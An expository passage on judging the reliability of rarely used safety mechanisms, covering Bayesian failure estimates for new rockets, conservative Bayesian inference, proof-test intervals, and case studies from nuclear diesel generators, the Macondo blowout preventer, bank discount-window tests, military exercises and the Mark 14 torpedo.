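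In 2000 the FAA proposed using fixed failure probabilities of 31 per cent for each of a vehicle's first 15 flights and 10 per cent for each of the next 15. A study of first and second launches then showed that the developer's experience made a large difference to the failure rate, and the FAA adopted a more flexible method in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). Cross and Vesely made a similar count of launches at NASA in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). According to PolicyRisk's *Rockets Beware* (2025), the draft guidance on section 450.131 that the FAA announced in August 2025, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, includes a newer count.

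| Source | First and second flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2005 | Developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| FAA, 2005 | Experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Cross and Vesely | Experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| FAA, draft | New vehicles from new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% |

The two rows for experienced developers differ by a factor of almost three, largely because the analysts defined the class differently. The 2005 guide counted a developer as experienced if it had produced at least one vehicle with a failure probability of 33 per cent or less. Cross and Vesely required five successful launches. They also counted a major modification of an existing rocket as a new vehicle, so their class included many modified versions of rockets that already worked.

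To allow for the small samples, the 2005 guide set the starting value at the upper end of a 60 per cent confidence interval, which was about 86 per cent for the inexperienced developers and 40 per cent for the experienced ones. The FAA could then adjust this value for the circumstances of a particular launch.

In its draft guidance, the FAA suggests a way to test whether a class should be split. It divides the 67 flights into three groups according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The groups had 10 failures in 14 flights, 4 in 27 and 5 in 26. The FAA adds each count to a Jeffreys prior and compares the resulting beta distributions. The first hardly overlaps with the others, which justifies a separate class for that group, but the other two overlap too much to justify separating them. An analyst who tries enough ways of dividing 67 flights will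 eventually find a group that looks different by chance. The FAA partly guards against this by asking for a logical reason for each division, which rules out its example of putting every fourth flight in a separate group.

The choice of prior also determines how much a successful flight changes the estimate. Pooling the two overlapping groups gives 9 failures in 53 flights, or a beta prior with an average failure probability of 17.6 per cent. Two successful flights lower this only to 17.0 per cent. Cross and Vesely start a hypothetical two-stage rocket at 13.4 per cent and reduce this to 7.0 per cent after one success and 4.8 per cent after two. Their figures match a beta prior with a weight of only about one flight. This prior assumes that new rockets differ widely, so a first success reveals a lot about the particular rocket, whereas the pooled prior assumes that all the rockets are alike.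 Neither assumption is obviously right, and a company with two successful flights would have a strong interest in the first because it gives a lower estimate of failure.

Cross and Vesely did their study because NASA's engineering models had predicted far fewer early failures than occurred. The models described mature vehicles and left out or underestimated the design errors, installation errors and poor quality control that engineers find and correct over the first flights. As a result, a vehicle can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature. Such errors are a serious concern for idle safety mechanisms, which may stay in service for decades without the early demands that would expose them. An estimate based on the failure rates of proven parts would have missed the fault in the Glória's brakes.

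Developers can still argue for a lower starting value. In Cross and Vesely's example, credit for motors and engines that had flown on other rockets lowers the value from 13.4 per cent to about 9 per cent. The FAA's draft also lets operators weight each earlier flight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity. The FAA lists safety culture and staff turnover among the things to compare, but acknowledges that outsiders have limited insight into them. To catch estimates that are too low, the draft says operators should reconsider their method if the last two failures are closer together than 1/(1.5 × P) flights, where P is the predicted failure probability. For a prediction of 5 per cent, that means a gap of 13 flights or fewer.

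### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few safety mechanisms have a record comparable to that of rocket launches. Without one, choosing a beta prior means specifying a probability for every possible failure chance, and hardly anyone can defend so many numbers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that analysts mostly choose standard priors for mathematical convenience. This does little harm when there are plenty of failures, because the data soon outweigh the prior. Catastrophic failures are almost always too rare for that, and even when one happens, engineers usually redesign the machine, so the old data no longer apply.

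*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor. She states only a probability θ that the mechanism has no fault and will never fail, without saying how the remaining 1 − θ is spread over the failure chances above zero. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the tests.

Imagine first that a faulty mechanism would have one particular failure chance, x. The probability of n passes is then θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n, because a sound mechanism always passes and a faulty one passes n times with probability (1 − x)^n. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure chance after n passes is

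(1 − θ) x (1 − x)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n]

The conservative estimate, M, is the largest value that this expression takes for any x between 0 and 1. Spreading the probability 1 − θ over several values of x can't produce a higher estimate. For every x, the numerator is at most M times the denominator. Averaging each of them over any spread of values preserves that inequality, so the new fraction can't exceed M. Zhao and colleagues credit Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) with the proof that the worst prior has only two points.

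If θ = 0.5 and there have been no tests, the expression is x/2. This is largest when x = 1, so the estimate is 50 per cent, since a faulty mechanism might fail every time. After 100 passes, that is no longer possible, and the worst value of x is about 1.26 per cent. A much larger x would have made the passes very unlikely, and a much smaller one would add little to the estimate. A mechanism with a 1.26 per cent failure chance passes 100 tests 28 per cent of the time, so the probability that the mechanism is faulty falls from 50 to 22 per cent. The new estimate is 22 per cent of 1.26 per cent, or about 0.28 per cent.

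| Passes without a failure | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 0.37% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.28% | 0.039% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.028% | 0.0039% | 0.10% |

After 100 passes, the conservative method gives 0.28 per cent and the rule of succession gives 0.98, even though the conservative method is designed to be pessimistic. Its estimate is lower because the assessor began with an even chance (θ = 50 per cent) that the mechanism never fails, while the uniform prior behind the rule of succession gives that possibility zero probability. If she lowers θ below about 12 per cent, the conservative estimate becomes the higher of the two. Both methods give 50 per cent at zero passes, but this is a coincidence, because the conservative method gets that figure by assuming that half of all such mechanisms are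 useless.

A fairer comparison is with the Haldane-type prior, which starts from the same 50 per cent chance but spreads the remaining probability evenly. After 100 passes, it gives a failure chance of about 0.01 per cent. The conservative estimate is nearly 30 times higher, entirely because it does not assume an even spread.

The result now depends on θ, the prior probability that the mechanism never fails. "Never fails" is false for a valve that can rust. It makes more sense for software and for design faults, which are either present or not. An assessor could reasonably use the method to judge whether a brake's design is strong enough, and treat wear separately. She could take θ from a reference class, such as the share of comparable designs that later turned out to have no serious error. Zhao and colleagues also allow a different kind of statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that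 the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, which changes the form of the worst prior.

They tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves. They set the true chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 for each time the robot was in murky water. Starting from θ = 0.9, the estimate after 49 missions without such a failure was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. An overestimate of that size is acceptable for the sake of caution, though in a simulation the researchers know that the tests resemble actual use.

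A conservative estimate that meets its target is more reassuring than an ordinary one that does. Popov (2021) observes in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* that when a conservative estimate misses its target, the assessor can't tell whether the system is too unreliable or the estimate is too pessimistic. She then needs better evidence, which she can't get by raising the starting probability θ until the mechanism passes.

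### When a failure occurs

If θ is the only input, a single failure makes the estimate useless. The failure proves that the mechanism has a fault, and the assessor hasn't said how bad a fault could be. In the worst case, the mechanism fails almost every time, however many tests it has passed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend this result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor has given no reason to exclude it, even though it looks absurd for a system that has handled most of its demands.

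Their November 2025 paper extends the method so that she can give such reasons. She divides the possible failure chances into intervals and gives each a probability, based on whatever evidence she has, such as a formal analysis of the software or its record elsewhere. The method accepts any number of successes and failures, and gives the lowest probability that the next m demands will all succeed. As before, the worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends.

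One of Salako and Muhammad's examples shows how much an ordinary prior can affect the number of tests required without anyone noticing. Suppose that a regulator wants a 99 per cent probability that a system will handle its next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 tests without a failure. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure chances below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the number of tests rises to 46,861. That prior puts nearly all of its probability on a failure chance of about 1 in 4,200, which is hard to rule out by testing but high enough to matter over 46 demands. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had justified, had in effect replaced about nine-tenths of the tests that a cautious assessor would want.

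A failure raises the requirement to 9,229 tests in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. Testers often prefer to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite Bev Littlewood and David Wright (1997), who showed that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

### When the tests may not be independent

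All these calculations assume that the tests are independent once the failure chance is fixed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who doubts this. They add a second unknown, the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals the overall failure chance, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures and passes both tend to come in clusters. If λ = 1, the system always repeats its first result, so a thousand passes provide no more evidence than one.

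In the first example, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and she wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every passed test increases her confidence if she is certain that the tests are independent. But if she gives any probability to clustering, her conservative confidence rises for a while and then falls, even though the system keeps passing every test.

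A test record with far fewer failures than expected suggests that something is wrong with the tests. They may all have been easy, or the equipment that detects failures may not be working. For example, a system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests, but a worse system that always repeats its first result would pass them all if it passed the first.

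The decline disappears if she gives some probability to the system having no fault, since a faultless system would also pass a million tests. Her confidence then levels off at roughly θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the probability she gave to there being no fault and φ is the probability she gave to clustering. If θ is 70 per cent and φ is 10 per cent, her confidence cannot exceed 87.5 per cent, however many tests the system passes. To become more confident, she has to find out whether the tests are repeating themselves, perhaps by varying the conditions. A few isolated failures can even help, because they prove that the results vary. In an example about self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao found that confidence could eventually approach certainty only if there had been some failures.

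Very few idle mechanisms will be tested often enough for a record without failures to become suspicious. The ceiling on confidence matters more in practice, because it depends on the assessor's doubts about the tests and not on the number of tests.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Even a moderate reliability target is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. Section 450.145 of the US launch rules requires the equipment that ends the flight of a rocket heading off course to have a reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this by testing the whole system would take 2,995 activations without a failure, so the rule uses the term "design reliability" and accepts a combination of design, analysis and testing.

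Some industries aim for much greater reliability. Strigini and Wright mention nuclear protection systems with required or claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion per demand. By the rule of three, demonstrating the first would take about 30 million tests without a failure, or 57 years at one test a minute. Demonstrating the second would take 5,700 years at the same rate. If the system changed during that time, the earlier tests might no longer count.

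Two papers from 1993 made this argument for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that tests could not establish such figures in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian methods. After a long run without failure, an assessor with little prior information can give only about even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. The rule of succession likewise gave a brake with ten passes only a 52 per cent chance of ten more. Confidence that a system will run for a billion hours without failing would therefore require a failure-free record far longer than that.

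Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products or mathematical proof, could close the gap. They thought that it could strengthen a claim but could not justify figures like one in a billion. Under the conservative formula, the estimate for a mechanism that has passed 1,000 tests reaches a failure chance of 1 in a billion only if θ was at least 99.9997 per cent before the first test. That leaves a chance of no more than about 1 in 370,000 that the design has a fault. To get that from a reference class by the rule of succession, an assessor would need some 370,000 comparable designs, all without a fault. For comparison, Cross and Vesely found 151 early launches in 38 years, and 15 of them failed.

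## Regular tests and drills

Tests can improve a mechanism's reliability as well as measure it, because they reveal hidden failures that people can repair before an emergency. A *proof test* is a scheduled test meant to find such failures. How much it helps depends on how often people run it, which failures it can find and what harm it does.

### Decay between tests

Suppose that hidden failures arrive at a steady rate of λ a year, and that technicians test the mechanism every T years and repair whatever they find. At a time t after a test, the chance that the mechanism has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when it is small. If an emergency is equally likely to come at any moment between tests, the average chance that it finds the mechanism broken is

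(1/T) ∫ λt dt = λT/2

with the integral running from 0 to T. A mechanism that breaks once in 50 years on average (λ = 0.02) and gets a yearly test therefore has an average failure chance of 1 per cent. Monthly tests would bring it down to about 0.08 per cent.

Technicians test at the end of each interval, when decay has gone furthest, so the chance of failing a test is λT, or 2 per cent in this example. The share of failed tests then overstates the chance of failure in an emergency by a factor of two. It can also understate that chance if staff clean and lubricate the mechanism just before each test, because the mechanism is then in better condition than when it sits idle for the rest of the year.

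The timing of tests also matters if emergencies are seasonal. Suppose floods come in spring and two dam crews each test their gates once a year. Gates tested in summer will have had most of a year to deteriorate by the next flood season, while gates tested in late winter will have had almost no time.

### Failures that a test misses

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. *Test coverage*, C, is the share of possible hidden failures that a test would reveal, counting common failures more heavily than rare ones. Failures outside the test's coverage accumulate until an emergency exposes them or the mechanism retires. If its service life is L years, the average failure chance becomes

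CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

Take the same mechanism, with λ = 0.02 and a service life of 20 years.

| Testing programme | Failures the test can find | Failures it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests, 70% coverage | 0.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Monthly tests, 70% coverage | 0.06% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Yearly tests, 90% coverage | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Yearly tests, 70% coverage, one complete overhaul after 10 years | 0.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

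In the first row, nine-tenths of the failure chance comes from faults that the test can't find. Testing twelve times as often barely helps, whereas a single overhaul that restores everything almost halves the total. The averages also hide a trend. By its twentieth year, the mechanism in the first row has about an 11 per cent chance of carrying a fault that every test has missed. (The formula runs slightly high for periods this long. The exact figure for the 6.0 per cent is 5.8.)

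An outsider can often learn T, because maintenance plans and regulations specify it. Coverage is much harder to find out, and even the people who run the tests may be wrong about it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes an alarm at BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005. The alarm was supposed to sound when liquid in a drum rose too high and lifted a float. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably stopped the alarm from working properly, but this test concealed it. The manufacturer's method, raising the liquid, would have tested the float as well as the alarm.

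The formula does not cover a mechanism that was inadequate from the start, like the Glória's brakes. If an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, and no scheduled test would reveal it, she has to add about five percentage points to the estimated probability of failure, however good the maintenance is.

### When testing does harm

Many mechanisms are out of action while someone tests them. If each test takes a time τ, the mechanism is unavailable for a fraction τ/T of the time, and the total to minimise is

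λT/2 + τ/T

Setting the derivative to zero gives T = √(2τ/λ). For λ = 0.02 a year and an eight-hour test, the best interval is about three and a half months. Testing more often than that loses more availability than it gains from repaired faults.

People also make mistakes during tests, such as leaving a valve closed or a wire loose. Suppose each test has a chance β of leaving a hidden fault that lasts until the next test. This adds about β to the average failure chance whatever the interval, because more frequent tests find such faults sooner but also create more of them. If one test in 200 leaves a fault, the failure chance can't fall much below 0.5 per cent. Wear from testing has a similar effect if the test puts real strain on the equipment.

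Testing can do harm, which is a legitimate reason to test less, but only for the particular tests that do the harm. An operator who gives this reason should be able to say how long the test takes, what it wears out, and how often it has left something broken.

### Emergency diesel generators

American nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems when the grid fails. Staff start them for tests many times a year, so their performance is unusually well documented for standby equipment. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) gives yearly counts for the emergency power systems of 93 reactors. The ten-year figures below are sums of those counts.

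| Type of failure | 2024 | 2015–2024 | Ten-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 8 in 3,828 starts | 85 in 39,194 starts | 0.22% |
| Starts, but fails to take load or to run for the first hour | 9 in 3,325 demands | 88 in 34,094 demands | 0.26% |
| Fails later in the run | 6 in 7,589 hours | 86 in 74,826 hours | 0.11% an hour |

The last row has the lowest rate, but it is an hourly rate. Over the remaining 23 hours of a day-long blackout, it adds up to a failure chance of about 2.6 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the first two rows together. A plant that only checked whether its generators start and run for an hour would test for less than a sixth of the total failure chance.

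The runs in these data are also fairly short. In 2024 the generators ran for an average of 2.3 hours beyond the first. An estimate for a whole day therefore depends heavily on a minority of long runs and on the assumption that the hourly rate stays constant.

Generators are out of service for maintenance more often than they fail to start. In 2024 they were unavailable for about 1.4 per cent of the time that the reactors were operating, more than six times the chance that a generator fails to start. A test record alone would not show this, because operators don't test a generator while it is dismantled for maintenance.

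More than 95 per cent of the demands in the data are tests. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, checked whether they predict what happens when the power really fails, using unplanned losses of power between 2003 and 2022. There were no failures in 597 starts (the industry's average rate predicted 1.3), one failure to take load in 347 demands (1.1 predicted), and four failures in 5,346 hours of later running (6.3 predicted).

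This is good evidence, particularly about whether generators keep running once started. In the real emergencies, generators ran for an average of about 15 hours after taking load, much longer than in typical tests, and did no worse than predicted. The evidence on starting is weaker because, by the rule of three, 597 starts without a failure rule out only failure chances above about 0.5 per cent, more than twice the rate in tests. The emergencies were also mostly of a kind that the generators could survive. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators, a risk that start tests could not have revealed.

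Some makes are less reliable than the average. Ma found that seven generators from two small manufacturers had failed 63 times, about three times as often as the industry's rates predicted. Faulty components and human error were the most common causes of failure overall, and the human errors came mainly from maintenance and operating procedures. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a generator at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland tripped during a routine test because of foreign material, which can easily get into an engine during maintenance.

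A hospital or airport can't simply apply the nuclear figures to its own generator. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, an analysis of two large sets of operating data, found that the usual reliability measures were inadequate for predicting performance in a grid outage. A planner also needs to know the chance that the generator is available when the outage begins.

### The blowout preventer at Macondo

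On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and 11 people died. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the seabed. One of these, the blind shear ram, is a pair of blades that cut through the drillpipe and then seal the well. An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the ram if an explosion severed the rig's power, communications and hydraulic lines.

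BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which ran the rig, ran weekly tests of the parts used in daily drilling. The required weekly test of the blind shear ram used a low-pressure closing function. In an emergency, the deadman used a separate high-pressure function. The regulations didn't require anyone to test that function or the deadman itself. According to a 2003 study for the offshore regulator, if the deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it didn't work when needed.

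The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either could close the ram. After the accident, investigators found wiring faults in both. In the blue pod, the faults had drained a battery, which left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve had two coils that should have worked together but were wired to oppose each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both powered. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a second flat battery had probably disabled one coil, which allowed the other to open the valve. The deadman therefore probably did work on the day of the accident, but only because the flat battery offset the wiring fault.

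The ram still didn't seal the well, because the drillpipe had buckled off-centre and the blades cut only part of it. According to the Board, the pipe bent because the crew had closed a different ram a few minutes earlier, which stopped the flow for a time but created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. The Board accepts that the evidence doesn't entirely exclude the different conclusions of other investigations, including that the blades first closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. On either account, the pipe was off-centre when the blades closed.

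The manufacturer's more thorough factory test would have found the wiring faults. It checks each of the deadman's four electronic units separately, and it cuts the power and hydraulics in both orders, power first and hydraulics first. According to the Board, neither pod could have passed this test. The yellow pod's valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig, and Transocean's own instructions for such work included a check that would have exposed the error. The Board found no record that anyone had done that check.

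No routine test would have shown whether the blades could cut an off-centre pipe. Cutting pipe can damage the blades, so crews test the ram with no pipe in it. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used a pipe thicker than the ram could reliably cut, according to the manufacturer's current guidance. The ram had cut such a pipe once, in 2003. After a single success, the rule of succession gives a one in three chance of failure the next time.

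After the accident, regulators began to require tests of the deadman, both on the rig and on the seabed. The Board objected in 2014 that these tests could miss the same faults. Either pod can complete the sequence, so a test of the whole system gives the same result whether one pod works or both do. A crew with one dead pod could keep passing the test for years while believing it had a backup.

The crew also had to notice that the well was flowing and press the right buttons. A Norwegian industry guideline requires some of a blowout preventer's functions to fail less than once in 100 demands, but this covers only what happens after someone presses the button. The Board thought that level would be hard to reach if the person were counted as part of the system. Equipment tests provide almost no evidence about how the person will perform, which is why organisations hold drills.

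### Testing access to emergency loans

A *drill* rehearses people and procedures, with or without the equipment. Their readiness also decays, because trained staff leave and the rest forget. Unlike equipment, people usually know they are being tested, and they learn from the test. A drill they expect shows how well they perform when prepared, so the result is closer to an upper limit on their performance than to an average.

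Banks can rehearse borrowing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its *discount window* lends to banks that need cash and can pledge assets as collateral. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in a single day. The bank tried to borrow from the window but struggled to move its collateral there in time, and regulators closed it the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later. The Federal Reserve's review found that SVB had not tested its ability to borrow during 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window* (2024) says Signature had not run a test for five years, didn't know basic procedures, and tried to pledge assets that the window doesn't accept.

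A small test loan would have helped with some of this. To get one, a bank must sign the legal agreements, pledge acceptable collateral, find the right person to call, and receive the money in the right account. The test will probably reveal a problem with any of these steps.

A test shows much less about whether a large loan would work in a panic. A bank can pledge collateral for a test weeks in advance, whereas SVB had to transfer assets within hours, before the window closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time (4 p.m. in California). Both banks had difficulty partly because they had to transfer collateral already pledged to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of lenders that many banks use first. A test with unpledged bonds would not have involved that step. A test also doesn't show whether the bank has enough collateral, or whether managers would borrow when they fear that depositors will hear of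 it.

In July 2023 US regulators issued guidance that encouraged but didn't require banks to pledge collateral to the Federal Reserve's discount window in advance and to test their access periodically, for example with small transactions. By the end of that year, 3,900 of 4,824 banks had signed up to use the window, but only 1,996 had pledged any collateral. A Senate bill would make tests compulsory. The window gained a web interface in 2024, so a bank that last tested its access before then tested a procedure that has since changed.

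Outsiders can see some of this, but only after two years, when the Federal Reserve publishes the details of each loan. It doesn't label the tests, so Huther and Gohel (2025), in *Learning from banks’ 2023 borrowing from the Fed*, tried to separate tests from real need using features such as the loan's length, how often the bank borrowed, and whether the amount was a round number. By their criteria, most borrowers were testing, even at the height of the pandemic. They also found banks that had tested only once over the years. They warn that the method is unreliable in a crisis, when supervisors may encourage healthy banks to borrow. In 2020 the largest banks took out loans in identical round amounts without needing the money.

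The Federal Reserve also tests its own market operations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which carries them out, holds *small-value exercises* for those it is authorised to conduct but seldom does. It announces the exercise, trades real securities or cash with its usual counterparties in small amounts, settles the trades and publishes the results. In the announcements, it tells investors not to infer anything about future policy from the exercises. The exercises test the staff, the computer systems and the counterparties' ability to respond, but the trades are too small to strain any of them.

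Real use is better evidence than a test. The New York Fed's standing repo facility, which lends cash overnight against government bonds, had seen little use since it opened in 2021. The bank added a regular morning operation in June 2025, and on 31 October firms borrowed about $50 billion. This showed that the facility could handle a large volume and that firms were willing to use it, but the borrowing came during an ordinary month-end squeeze, not a panic.

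### Would readiness have saved the banks?

Judging by the available figures, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) probably could not have survived its run even if it had been ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window. At the end of 2022, it had securities worth about $102 billion at market prices and loans of about $74 billion, and some of these assets already secured other borrowing. After depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next, according to testimony by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. To cover both days' withdrawals by borrowing, SVB would have had to pledge about four-fifths of its securities and loans, even if the window lent against their full value, which it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service says that trouble with the window sparked the failures of SVB and Signature Bank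 but was not the underlying cause.

First Republic Bank is the closest available comparison. It was able to borrow from the discount window, which is what a test would check, and it borrowed as much as $109 billion. It still failed on 1 May 2023, seven weeks after SVB. Huther and Gohel report that it still owed the Federal Reserve $79 billion.

Scott and Kortje disagree about SVB in *Lender of Last Resort*, arguing that it was solvent and had substantial collateral, but that operational limits and regulators' decisions prevented a sufficient loan. A loan on the first day might also have calmed depositors and reduced the second day's withdrawals. But whether SVB was solvent depends on how its bonds are valued. By Scott and Kortje's figures, it had about $16 billion of equity and an unrecorded loss of $15.1 billion on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. At market prices it had almost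 no equity left, so uninsured depositors, who held 93.8 per cent of the deposits by value, had good reason to withdraw their money.

Being ready to borrow might still have given the banks more time. First Republic lasted seven weeks, which may have allowed a more orderly closure, whereas SVB and Signature failed so suddenly that the government guaranteed their uninsured deposits. Quarterly tests of a bank's access to loans should therefore make a depositor more confident that it can borrow quickly, but hardly more confident that it would survive a run.

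### Two military exercises

Military exercises are among the largest drills, and they vary greatly in what they measure. In 1977 the US armed forces tested a network linking the computers of several regional commands. The network was part of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which was meant to carry warnings and information to commanders in a crisis. On average, only 38 per cent of attempts to send a message succeeded. William Broad reported the figure in *Science* in 1980, and Alan Borning cited it in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

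In the exercise, 38 per cent of attempts to send a message succeeded. If attempts were independent, a user would get a message through within three tries 76 per cent of the time, and would need seven tries to pass 95 per cent. But a message that fails because a computer is down will fail again a minute later, so the real figures were probably lower. The 38 per cent was not the chance that an order to nuclear forces would arrive, because those orders had separate channels. Nobody was attacking the network during the exercise, so it probably performed better than it would have in a war.

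Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise held in the summer of 2002, cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. It combined computer simulation with live forces to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them, and he attacked first, with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

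The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by ordering his side to switch on air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them and forbidding it to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He stopped commanding his side in protest. The US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, later acknowledged in its report that the constraints had scripted the outcome and ensured an American victory.

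The simulated ships were refloated so that the exercise could continue. Thousands of soldiers and sailors had come to practise landings and other operations, and the commanders had only a short time with them. The live units did learn whether they could carry out those operations together, and the staffs learned whether their communications worked.

But the final victory was no evidence that the new methods would win a war, because the script had the American side winning whether the methods were good or bad. The early defeat did provide evidence, since the American side could have won that part. However, it was only one trial, and a computer model decided how many missiles got through, so the result might have exaggerated the danger. The commanders could have learned more by running the attack again with different assumptions about the ships' defences.

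## Proxy tests, when the real emergency cannot be staged

Nobody can start a smallpox epidemic to try out a drug, or a nuclear war to see whether the warheads explode. People instead use a *proxy test*, which replaces part of the real emergency with a substitute. They may replace the patient with a monkey, the explosion with a computer model, or the epidemic with a questionnaire. Passing is evidence that the mechanism would work only to the extent that the test would reveal the problems that would make it fail in a real emergency. Weapons aren't safety mechanisms, but they provide some of the most useful evidence about how good proxy tests are, because their proxy results could later be compared with their performance in a war or a more realistic test.

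### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks a mechanism is as likely to be sound as unsound. It then passes a proxy test that 95 per cent of sound mechanisms and 30 per cent of unsound ones would pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

If 80 per cent of unsound mechanisms would also pass, the result is

P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

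Sound mechanisms pass at the same rate in both calculations, but the pass is much weaker evidence in the second because most unsound mechanisms would have passed too. To estimate the share of unsound mechanisms that would pass, an assessor can list the ways the mechanism might fail in the emergency and ask which of them the test could reveal. This is the question of test coverage again, except that a proxy can also miss faults that appear only under real conditions.

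Repeating a weak proxy test may not help. Suppose that 95 per cent of sound mechanisms and 80 per cent of unsound ones pass the test, and that each mechanism would get the same result every time. If the probability that a mechanism is sound starts at 0.5, one pass raises it to 0.54, and nine more passes leave it there. An assessor who wrongly treated the ten tests as independent would raise it to 0.85.

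A failed test can be much more informative than a pass. With the same numbers, a failure lowers the probability that the mechanism is sound from 0.5 to 0.07 if 30 per cent of unsound mechanisms pass, and to 0.2 if 80 per cent do. This holds only because sound mechanisms rarely fail the test. If the proxy is harder than the real emergency in some respect, a sound mechanism may fail it.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

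American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. It had a magnetic exploder, which was meant to detonate the warhead beneath a ship, where it would do the most damage, and a contact exploder for direct hits. In 1926 the Navy had fired two live torpedoes with an early magnetic exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank it. Those were the only live-fire tests before the war, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an online encyclopaedia. After one failure in two trials, the rule of succession gives a 50 per cent chance that the next shot fails.

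The Navy relied on trials without a live warhead to check the torpedo's running depth. We Are The Mighty, a popular military history site, attributes the later depth errors to faulty measuring equipment and to test warheads that differed in buoyancy from the real ones. The depth recorder had much the same error as the torpedo's own depth control, so a torpedo that ran too deep was almost certain to pass.

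The Mark 14 had three main faults:

- It ran about 10 feet (3 metres) deeper than its setting.
- The magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all. One reason, according to the University of Houston, was that the earth's magnetic field in the Pacific differs from the field in the North American waters where the exploder had worked.
- The contact exploder's trigger could bend on impact before it set off the warhead.

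Weapons and Warfare points out that each fault hid the next. A torpedo that ran too deep passed under its target, which looked like bad aim or a bad exploder. Once crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes passed close enough to test the magnetic exploder, and its failures became clear. While that exploder was in use, its failures were hard to distinguish from failures on direct hits. After crews switched it off, detonation depended entirely on the contact exploder. The same can happen in any chain of steps, because a trial that fails at an early step provides no evidence about the later ones.

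The corrections took almost two years of war. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates the official admission of the depth error to August 1942, the order to disable the magnetic exploder to June 1943, and the repair of the contact exploder to September 1943. Peacetime cost-cutting and secrecy had contributed to the faults, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, was reluctant to accept good evidence of them. Many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. That may have improved their chances, but it made the combat record harder to interpret.

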